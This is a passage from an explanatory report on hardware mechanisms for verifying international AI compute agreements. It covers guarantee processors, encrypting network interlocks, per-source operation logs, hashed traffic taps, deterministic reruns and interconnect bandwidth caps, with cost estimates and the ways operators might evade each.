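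The processors therefore have to divide the analysis and pass on summaries, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the weights. Some rules can be checked with only a small summary. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, for a cap on total operations, a list of separate counts for a million contributing accelerators takes about 30 megabytes. Checking a rule about how a model was trained takes much more of the graph, and nobody yet knows how far the processors could compress it without losing the evidence of a violation.

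### Open designs and working hardware

Petrie and Aarne recommend starting from existing open-source security chips. OpenTitan and Caliptra are designs for a root of trust, the small component that starts first, protects a device's keys and checks the firmware that the other parts load. Caliptra is meant for data-centre chips. The company zeroRISC has worked on secure boot for OpenTitan, using signatures that should resist attacks by quantum computers. This resistance matters for hardware that may stay in service for years.

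These designs cover the processor's identity and signatures, but not the rechecking. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations a second, so rechecking 1/192 of them takes about 10^13 operations a second. Small control processors are far slower, so a full guarantee processor would need a separate arithmetic unit, and also fast encryption hardware if it is part of a NIC. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open processor block with the required features would take 10 to 40 person-years. They add about 20 person-years for the language that describes compute graphs and the system that checks them, and about four for tools that translate existing kernels into that language.

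Hardware built so far does much less. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The recordings in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) come from an Nvidia H200 supplied by Amodo Design, a company that rents out GPUs fitted with measuring equipment. Both setups measure an accelerator from outside without rechecking its arithmetic. In April 2026, Ansari placed the flexHEG design in the category "requires R&D", which covers technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari also warns that putting all the checks in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

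The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, aimed at a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then develop it into a product. Petrie and Aarne suggested a budget of $10 million to $100 million for a broader effort that includes the secure enclosure, and estimated that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate. They hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, which looks unlikely given how little of the system anyone has publicly demonstrated.

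## Interlocks on the network path

An interlock sits on the route that data must take to reach or leave an accelerator. Accelerators in different servers must exchange intermediate results to train a model together, and the interlock reads the same bytes that the receiving accelerator uses. An operator who substitutes false data therefore spoils their own training run. To send the real data another way, they would need a hidden connection through the secure enclosure. By contrast, when a verifier's card reads an accelerator's memory, the operator controls the data's route to the card and can supply invented answers.

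Petrie and Aarne argue that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers need to know little about the chip's circuits and don't have to trust them. Engineers could quickly adapt the interlock to a new type of accelerator, and the chip's maker would have to share less information.

An interlock that can read the bytes may still be unable to interpret them, because an operator can scramble data on the accelerator before sending it and unscramble it on arrival. The interlock can more reliably establish facts that don't depend on what the data means, such as which accelerators exchanged data, how much they exchanged and how much computing went into producing it.

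An interlock could be a block on the accelerator's die, a chiplet (a small separate die in the same package), part of the HBM, or a relay or switch on the network. The closer it is to the die, the more data it has to handle. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its HBM, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the route to the wider network. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a chiplet beneath the HBM that would observe memory traffic, including instructions for the GPU. The chiplet would have much better access than a NIC, but it requires newly built accelerators. For chips already in use, the NIC is the most practical place for an interlock.

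An interlock has to keep pace with the network, so operators may need to replace it when they move to faster links, whereas a power sensor can stay in place. Petrie and Aarne propose limiting the guarantee processor to reading a buffer inside the NIC and controlling the encryption hardware, and leaving the rest of the high-speed design to network engineers. A simpler version would only read the buffer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) includes passive taps in its design for recording traffic. These taps put less strain on the network but cannot hold data back.

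### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already runs its servers with cards in this position. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server in which customers' software runs on the main board and one or more Nitro cards, each with its own processor and firmware, handle all of the server's outside connections, including networking and storage. The cards plug into the main board through PCIe.

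The main card, the Nitro Controller, also determines whether the server can start. A security chip on the main board holds the CPUs in reset until the Controller has checked its own firmware and then the board's. A guarantee processor could use the same arrangement to keep a server from starting until it has verified the server's configuration. AWS can also update the cards' firmware with signed software packages while customers' jobs are running.

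Nitro cards encrypt traffic between servers with keys that, according to AWS, neither its staff nor software on the main board can read. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the GB200 rack and servers with Amazon's own Trainium2 accelerators as supported. Encryption works only if the servers are in the same region and on the same or linked private networks, and if the traffic does not pass through equipment such as a load balancer. Traffic within tightly connected clusters also goes through the card, even though it bypasses the operating system to save time. According to *Data protection*, encryption does not affect performance. These are AWS's claims about its own product, and they cover only encryption, whereas a guarantee processor would also have to count operations and check rules.

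Nitro also solves a different trust problem, protecting customers from each other and from AWS employees. AWS designs the cards and signs their firmware, but in an international agreement the operator is the party under suspicion, so a rival state would have no reason to trust a card the operator had designed. The cards also usually sit in the same case as the main board, in buildings that AWS controls. Nitro is good evidence that a separate card can handle a server's traffic at full speed, but it has not had to resist attacks by its owner.

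One of Nitro's design rules might still reassure a state that fears foreign backdoors. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components in normal operation never start a connection to the outside and only reply to commands. A state could check that an interlock built on the same rule sends nothing unprompted.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

An interlock can do more if it encrypts the data as well as reading it. Each guarantee processor has a private key and a matching public key, and anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Public-key encryption is too slow for bulk data, so the processors use it only to share session keys, which are secret keys that the sender and receiver both use to encrypt and decrypt the data.

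Petrie and Aarne set out the following procedure:

1. The developer declares a network graph, which lists every device in the cluster by its identity number and states which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it will send to.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can ask an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on time or bandwidth. Alternatively, it can look the keys up in a table stored on the device.
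4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends the results.
6. Each receiver recovers the session key with its private key and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. The receiver loads the session key into the engine on its incoming path and uses it to decrypt the sender's data.

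A device outside the graph can copy the traffic but cannot read it. A regulator could therefore limit a training run to a fixed set of accelerators without knowing anything about the model.

The choice in step 3 determines how much an outsider learns. If every cluster needs approval, the governance system has a record of each configuration before work begins. Approval also reduces the public-key encryption the devices must do, which could become a burden in a very large cluster where every device sends to every other. But it requires guarantee processors to contact an outside system, contrary to Nitro's rule. A local table avoids this, though somebody has to compile it. Nvidia already supplies one for checking its chips offline. For an agreement among states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own list of genuine devices, so that anyone can compare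 the lists.

AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators, so each sender saves work by using a single session key for all its receivers. But someone who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends to it, and could then read those senders' traffic and forge messages in their names. To expose forgeries, each sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a short code computed from its recent messages.

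Some network switches also add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. They can't do this with encrypted data, so each of those switches would need a guarantee processor too.

### The cost of encrypting each link

The procedure uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. AES generates a stream of random-looking bits, which the engine combines with the data to encrypt it. The engine can generate the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. The receiver uses a tag, which GCM computes from the encrypted data, to detect any alteration. The engine must never reuse a stream's starting number with the same key, because a single repeat could let an attacker work out secret information.

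Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing this takes in terms of an H100, which performs 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations a second. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of an H100's arithmetic is then:

bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Operations a second | Share of an H100 |
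|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM traffic | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% |
| All NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% |
| All PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, which would give 11%. The stated 0.5% is correct for PCIe's 128 gigabytes a second.

The percentages roughly indicate the circuitry and power needed, though a dedicated engine would be more efficient than a GPU. By the same method, encrypting the 50 gigabytes a second that each GPU in a GB200 rack can send through its NIC would take about 0.2% of an H100, and encrypting the 200 gigabytes a second of the Vera Rubin generation would take about 0.8%. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 NIC already includes encryption hardware and handles 100 gigabytes a second. The computing needed for encryption is therefore a weak objection to an interlock in the NIC, but a much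 stronger one to an interlock on the memory.

If an interlock still cannot keep up, it could authenticate only a sample of the traffic. Sender and receiver share a secret random seed that determines which blocks carry a genuine tag, and the rest carry a dummy that looks the same. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags, so an attacker cannot use a captured device to find out which changes would go unnoticed. If receivers check one block in 1,000, an attacker who alters a single block will almost certainly go undetected, but one who alters 3,000 has about a 5% chance of doing so. The data is no longer secret under this scheme. Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate the most important messages, such as operation counts.

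### Counting operations across a cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold as a processing speed or as a total number of operations. To check a total, the verifier has to know how much computing went into a model across all the contributing accelerators. A developer could easily falsify its own accounts, for example by claiming that 80% of a data centre is serving users while the whole building trains one model, or by presenting the stages of one long training run as several unrelated projects.

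Interlocks can prevent this by attaching a record of past computing to the data itself. Each interlock first estimates how many operations its own accelerator has performed, perhaps from the accelerator's performance counters, the kernels sent to it or its power use. The need for such measurements is a weak point in the black-box argument, because network traffic alone does not reveal how much arithmetic an accelerator has done. An interlock that used none of them could calculate the total as if the accelerator had run at peak speed since it started. That would overstate the total, as real jobs run below peak speed.

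A single running total would also double-count operations. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and count to B. B performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to the 2,000 on its own counter, it gets 5,000, although the two accelerators have performed only 3,000 operations. Accelerators in large training runs constantly exchange results, so the error would grow with every exchange.

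Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate count for each source:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock gives the session a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the message.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps whichever count is higher.

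In the example, A's log would show 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. Repeating the exchange doesn't cause double counting, because the interlock compares old and new counts for the same source instead of adding them. The log travels with every message, whatever the message contains, so the operator gains nothing by scrambling the data.

The method counts everything a source had done by the time it sent the data, useful or not, but it can miss work that leads to no message. If a developer has many accelerators generate synthetic reasoning examples and most attempts fail, the attempts that send nothing back do not appear in the final log, even though the developer needed them to find the successes.

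Long messages create another gap, because the accelerator could keep computing after the interlock has sent the log and use the new results in the rest of the message. To account for this, the interlock can add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. It also has to hold incoming data until the message is finished, so that work done elsewhere cannot affect the rest of it. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't accumulate because receivers keep the highest value for each source.

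Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session's identity and 12 for the count, plus one bit for the type of source. A log of a million accelerators therefore takes about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. A 50-gigabyte-a-second NIC sends that in 0.6 milliseconds, which adds little to a transfer of several gigabytes. The log would add proportionally much more to a job that sends many short messages. Devices along the path could shorten the log by combining the counts for a group of accelerators, if the network's topology allows it.

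### Data from outside the cluster

The count is only as reliable as the record of what enters the cluster. A developer could train a model up to the cap, save the weights, and load them into a second cluster as if they were ordinary data. An operator could also declare two clusters in one data centre and secretly connect them with a bridge device that carries results from one to the other. Encryption helps because data from another guarantee processor comes with a valid tag, so the interlock can treat everything else as outside data.

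Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to handle outside data. In the first, the interlock logs the data's size and a hash of it. An auditor separately inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and publishes a hash of the data they approve as human-generated. A verifier can then check that the two hashes match. The hash adds only 32 bytes to the log.

The alternative is to admit outside data only after a delay. An auditor could confirm having seen the data's hash months earlier, or the developer could show that the hash was already in a public blockchain. If interlocks stopped every run at 10^26 operations and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need ten runs in sequence to reach 10^27. The nine waits between them would take 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and put the total at 30 months or more.

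A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from combining clusters in parallel, because accelerators training together exchange results so often. The interlock could impose that delay itself if it had room to store the outside data.

Live messages from a chatbot's users can't be audited or held for three months. The interlock would have to let small amounts of unexplained data through immediately, and it would record the running total so that a large one would be noticed. Petrie and Aarne do not say how large this allowance should be. It would have to be much smaller than a set of model weights but large enough for normal service, and a patient operator could still try to move weights through it in pieces.

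### Traffic that does not pass through the NIC

The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, so an interlock in the NIC misses a job that runs entirely inside the rack. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) gives the rack's peak speed as 360 petaflops in an 8-bit number format, or 3.6 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed the rack performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a day. The time it would need to train a model without using its NICs is:

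| Operations in the training run | Time for one rack at peak speed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 days |
| 10^25 | 10.6 months |
| 10^26 | 8.8 years |

Real runs would take longer, since no job keeps a rack at its peak speed. A single rack is therefore unlikely to break a cap of 10^26 operations, but it could break a cap of 10^24. The gap also matters for rules about the kind of work, such as a ban on certain training methods, because a developer could break those rules with much less computing.

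Running a finished model is even easier to hide this way. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, and DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, takes about 0.7 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A rack could hold the whole model and answer questions with only short pieces of text entering and leaving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separately proposes capping the speed of links between groups of accelerators, but a cap would prevent this hidden use only if the groups were small enough.

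NVLink can also make the operation count too low. If each compute tray has its own interlocks and enclosure, all 18 trays could train a model together over NVLink and then export it through the NICs of one. The log would show only that tray's operations, about one-eighteenth of the true figure. One remedy is to treat the rack as a single source and add up its trays' counts, assuming that any GPU in the rack may have influenced any other. Inspectors would then have to confirm which trays share a rack.

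The problem is not limited to Nvidia. AWS connects up to 64 of its Trainium2 chips through NeuronLink, its own equivalent of NVLink.

A designer could put guarantee processors in the NVLink switches and encrypt the traffic between the GPUs and the switches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 3% of an H100's computing power for each H100 connected. But Nvidia designs both the GPUs and the switches, so an outside company could not do this alone. Without Nvidia's help, the verifier has to rely on HBM samples read through PCIe, which the operator might falsify.

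Saved weights and users' messages usually enter a GB200 rack through its BlueField-3 cards rather than its scale-out NICs, so an interlock that replaced only the scale-out NICs would miss much of the outside data that the operation count depends on. The verifier would have to replace or control the BlueField-3 cards too, and the enclosure would have to block any other connection. The host CPU's instructions reach the GPUs without leaving the tray, so the CPU has to be inside the enclosure with them.

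### Replacing the network cards of large cloud companies

An NVL72 rack has one scale-out NIC per GPU, so equipping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would mean replacing about 100,000 NICs, plus the storage cards. For the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, the cards may cost less than replacing the companies' own network systems, for which Petrie and Aarne give no figure.

In Amazon's system, the cost of replacing the network card would come from making the new card work with everything around it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* describes how Amazon's own protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram, spreads traffic over many paths and routes around congestion and failures. A replacement card would have to support this protocol at full speed, or Amazon would have to change the network. The card would also have to work with Amazon's management systems, storage encryption and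 method of updating servers. The Nitro Controller would be harder still to replace. It checks the rest of the server's firmware and starts the machine, so removing it would mean redesigning the security of the whole server.

Amazon could instead add the checks to its existing cards. Petrie and Aarne recommend studying whether NICs such as ConnectX and Nitro could run them with their designers' help. This would avoid most of the disruption, but Amazon would write and sign the firmware that monitors Amazon. Other parties would need to inspect that firmware and have some control over which versions the cards accept. A later card could include a separate guarantee processor with an open design, but that would mean waiting for new hardware.

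A relay between the existing NIC and the network switch would leave Nitro in place, but Nitro encrypts traffic before it leaves the card, so the relay could not read it without Amazon's session keys. The relay could still measure how much each server sends, block destinations that are not in the declared graph and attach operation logs to the traffic. It could not compare network data with the contents of the accelerator's memory, and the ability to do so is one of the main reasons for choosing the NIC.

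## Recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster

Fitting an interlock to every server means replacing thousands of network cards. A verifier could instead record traffic on the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world, using network taps, which copy data as it passes. Only a few fibres leave even a very large data centre, and an operator who controls its accelerators from outside has to use them. Instructions and users' questions come in through them, and answers and finished models go out.

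Naci Cankaya and four colleagues set out a detailed design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in April 2026. The design assumes a cluster that serves a language model to outside customers. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, but can later demand a check of the data behind any of them.

A verifier can learn more from recorded traffic than from an interlock's count of operations. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, argues that totals are of little help in determining whether an operator runs only approved models or uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so an operator who cheats has to guess what future software will be able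 to detect.

### Hashes as commitments

A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it is computed from. In this design it is 32 bytes long, however much data it covers. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from its hash or find other data with the same hash. An operator who hands over a hash has therefore committed to that data, because only the original will match the hash later.

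The procedure works as follows:

1. All traffic in or out passes through a gateway, which computes a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
2. The gateway sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre gives the operator a copy, and both sides note when each hash arrives.
3. The operator stores the original data and a record of which questions and answers belong to which hash.
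4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The operator supplies the originals to a secure facility, which checks that they produce those hashes.
6. The facility reruns the declared work, compares the result with the recorded traffic and reports its verdict.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, a word or part of a word. One user's answer has 120 tokens and the next user's has 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so an operator challenged on it must supply both questions and both answers. The facility must then reproduce the same 150 packets in the same order. Covering more packets with each hash leaves fewer hashes to store but more computation to rerun per challenge. As with a co-processor's random checks, the number of challenges needed to catch false records depends on the fraction that are false,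 not on the amount of traffic.

A hash that covers very few tokens would leak information about them. If it covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary, typically about 200,000, and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could identify a sensible sequence of almost seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

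Encryption complicates where to put the gateway. Data centres often remove the encryption used on the public internet at their entrance, and the gateway would sit just behind that point. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the operator saves the keys for the facility. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) notes that the operator cannot do this when secure hardware holds the keys and prevents even the operator from extracting them. A tap between AWS servers or a relay beside the Nitro cards would face this problem.

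### Doing without a jointly trusted chip

The gateway's hash processor handles the operator's confidential data and reports to the verifier, so each side has reason to distrust it. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this problem, but it is extremely hard to prove that a chip has not been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that someone in the factory could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. According to Cankaya's working paper, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

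In the gateway, each side trusts its own chips and monitors the other's. The verifier relies on the hash processor, and the operator recomputes every hash from the stored originals to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The processor could still leak information to the verifier through the timing of its messages, so the hashes pass through a device that the operator controls, which forwards them on its own schedule. A second splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the hash processor for comparison, so that the verifier can tell whether this device altered them.

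A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light passes from one into the other. It has no circuits to sabotage, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope, so the two sides need to agree only on optical parts like these.

The gateway also needs random numbers, and anyone who chose them could hide messages in them. Each side's generator therefore commits to a number before receiving the other's. Both then reveal and combine their numbers, and the result is unpredictable as long as one of the numbers was. The generators do this in advance, so it doesn't delay packets.

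### Hidden channels through the gateway

An operator running a secret job could try to disguise its results as normal traffic. Much of the design of the gateway, which the paper calls the Secure Gateway Device, is meant to prevent this.

Packet timing and the physical properties of the light can carry information, so the gateway holds packets briefly and resends them on a fixed schedule. Packet headers, which tell network equipment where to deliver the data, contain fields the sender can fill freely. The gateway overwrites these fields with fixed values or with the jointly chosen random numbers, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. An operator could also send signals by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send only about a kilobit a day this way if its failure rate looked normal.

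The model's answers are a much larger channel for hidden messages. Language models usually choose at random among likely next tokens, and an operator could steer those choices. Rerunning the model with the recorded random seed removes most of this freedom, but the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences between the original run and the rerun. The paper puts the remaining channel at about 0.1 bits per token. If each of the 200,000 GPUs produced 2,000 tokens a second, together they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. The design does not limit hidden messages on the way in, because users can type anything.

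### Rerunning the declared work

Cankaya puts the secure facility inside the operator's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The facility has at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, reruns the declared work and checks it against the rules, and the facility releases nothing until the verdicts agree. The fast accelerators that do the rerun need not be trustworthy, because a small, simple device gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so they cannot copy it.

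The operator fails the challenge if the originals are missing or do not match their hashes. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If honest operators often produced mismatches, a cheating operator could blame a malfunction, and a verifier who treated every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

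The facility therefore needs computations that repeat almost exactly, but AI computations often do not. A GPU's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers, and that order can vary with the hardware, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips and how many requests a chip handles in one batch. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that these differences can change which token a model picks even when random sampling is off. In the experiments in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), however, a model on a local machine repeated itself exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

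One solution is to record the conditions of each run. Cankaya argues that only the batch size changes during normal use of a model, so an operator could log it for each step alongside a fixed description of the hardware and software. An emulator could then repeat the additions in the original order. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

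Developers can also make the original computation deterministic. DeepSeek has released software that does this for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted a deterministic method. The paper proposes an alternative that generates text normally, checks it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs.

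*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested a method for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when a customer has paid another company to do it. The test used models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and all 2,100 training steps replayed bit for bit. Each step took 9–11% longer in these runs, and 13% longer in a separate benchmark. A 10% slowdown on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would waste the computing power of about 9,000 of them. These runs were also tiny compared with the training of a leading model, which spreads the work over many thousands of chips.

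A critic on the forum version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, accepts that exact reruns work for one model answering questions but doubts that they can cover every training run in a large fleet. The critic argues that a single unpredictable component stops a rerun from matching the original, that vendors keep much of the software closed, and that any update could stop reruns from matching again. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it.

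A false record might even pass an exact rerun. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an operator might invent a record of training that never happened, perhaps with code that only appears to train a model. Possible safeguards include random starting weights, a random order for the training data, and tests of whether each saved version of the model has memorized the data it was just trained on. Few experiments have tested these safeguards. Random ordering also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

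### Work and cables that the taps miss

Taps at the edge of a cluster miss any job whose results stay inside the building. An operator could secretly train a model, keep it there, and send its short answers to questions out through a very slow hidden channel. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say that other evidence, such as taps inside the cluster, must show how the operator used the accelerators. As with receipts for a compute cap, the declared work must also account for the cluster's full capacity.

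Training is harder to monitor from the edge of a cluster than serving customers is, because most of its data moves between accelerators. Taps on the internal networks could record some of it. Cankaya's research note estimates that tapping the storage network would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total cost, and tapping the optical links between accelerators 0.2–1.5%. Data moves so fast there that Baker and colleagues expect each tap to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds or less, so the taps would have to record random samples. Baker and colleagues also call it an unsolved problem to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only its declared work. The copper links inside an NVL72 rack are even harder to tap, because an optical splitter cannot copy their electrical signals. Tapping them, like encrypting them, would probably require the manufacturers' help.

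The method also would not work if the verifier failed to tap even one cable. Data could bypass the gateway by radio, over power lines or on a drive carried out of the building, and the gateway's designers leave physical security to others. Cankaya's working paper proposes radio and sound sensors, cabling inspections, and monitoring of who enters and which devices they touch. The aim is to keep any leak below a few kilobits a second, since stopping every leak is probably impossible. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 100-character message would take less than a second. Like receipts, taps cover only the sites that the verifier knows about.

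### Cost and progress towards a working gateway

The edge hardware is cheap because far less data crosses the edge than moves inside. Cankaya's research note estimates that customer traffic for 200,000 GPUs comes to about 600 gigabits a second. The main parts are optical transceivers and FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Even for 100 times as much traffic, these parts would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate allows such a wide margin because nobody has yet published a reliable breakdown of the traffic at the edge of an AI data centre.

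Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs would produce about 1,260 petabytes of output traffic a year if every token travelled in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting. They estimate that hard drives to store a year's records would cost the operator about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping tokens and compressing the data could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

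By June 2026 the gateway existed only as a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. A basic demonstration would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one verification server.

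Several of the components already exist. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden channels from packet headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. One party controls the device in each of these systems, whereas the gateway has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. Its designers want security specialists to try to break it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes network taps as a more involved approach than limiting the speed of the links between groups of accelerators.

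## Limiting interconnect bandwidth to cap cluster size

Limiting fast data exchange to small groups of accelerators makes it very slow to train one large model on thousands of them, but the operator can still use them to answer customers' questions. The verifier checks the limit by inspecting cables and network equipment. It needs no access to the model, code or data, and it doesn't have to interpret recorded traffic. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include restrictions on bandwidth or delay.

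### Data sent in training and in serving

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The accelerators process a batch of text, calculate a gradient for each parameter (a number showing how to change it) and update the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, list four ways to divide this work:

- Data parallelism: each group of accelerators holds a copy of the whole model and processes different text. The groups then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same change.
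- Tensor parallelism: the accelerators split the matrices inside each layer and exchange partial results at every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism: each group holds different layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next group.
- Expert parallelism: in a mixture-of-experts model, different accelerators hold different experts.

Adding up the gradients requires a minimum amount of traffic. If N groups each hold a partial sum, at least N − 1 messages must pass before any group can hold the full total, and each of the other N − 1 groups must then receive at least one more. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages, or almost two per group when N is large. Each group therefore receives an average of about two numbers per parameter at every step. If the network switches do the adding, this falls by about half.

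Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, on ordinary H100 clusters, interconnect traffic would start to leave GPUs idle in three-month training runs above about 10^28 operations. A bandwidth cap deliberately creates the same bottleneck at a much smaller scale.

Serving a model requires little traffic outside the group of accelerators that holds it. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare serving and training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They estimate that 128 H100s serving the model could read about 40,000 tokens of users' text a second and write about 8,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each can be identified with 17 bits, and the traffic comes to 85 kilobytes a second in and 17 kilobytes a second out. When Meta trained the model, the same number of GPUs had to send 812 gigabytes of gradients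 and receive as much back every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 gigabytes a second each way, 1.5 million times the incoming traffic needed for serving.

The serving figure is a rough extrapolation from a test on 16 GPUs. The training figure assumes that a central server adds up the gradients, so each group receives only the total. Even a large error in either figure would leave a wide gap between them.

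Serving still needs fast links inside the group, because the model takes about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of HBM.

### The H800 and the fixed set

The US export controls of October 2022 included an early limit on interconnect bandwidth. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded a threshold for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia's H100 has a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with the same processing performance but a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second, and could sell it there without a licence.

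The limit applied only to the links inside a server. Each H800 could still use a 400-gigabit NIC to reach GPUs in other servers, and nothing limited how many GPUs a buyer connected. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which helped make up for the slower links.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and relied on processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under control. In January 2026 BIS (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for China for chips, such as the H200, that fall below a performance threshold and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The memory bandwidth limit restricts how fast one chip can work but not how many chips can work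 together. Ansari notes that the US controls assume buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips, but do not provide a way to stop them.

A 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", in which the manufacturer would build accelerators that communicate at full speed with a predetermined set of other chips and only slowly with everything else. A buyer could then own 100,000 accelerators without being able to use them efficiently as one cluster.

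Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for chips already in use. They call each group of chips a pod and use network equipment to create its boundary. Their example pod has 128 H100s, because Meta used that many for each copy of the model in most of Llama's training, and because that is enough to serve such a model efficiently. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists the sizes of existing groups of accelerators with fast links as 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack, 384 processors in Huawei's CloudMatrix and 4,096 chips in Google's TPU v4 pod. A limit of 128 would leave the Nvidia rack intact but require Huawei's and Google's customers to divide their machines.

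Pod size also determines what an operator can train without crossing the boundary. At a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second per chip, 128 H100s would need about 46 days for 10^24 operations and 15 months for 10^25. Google rates its 4,096-chip pod at about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, so it would reach 10^25 in three and a half months.

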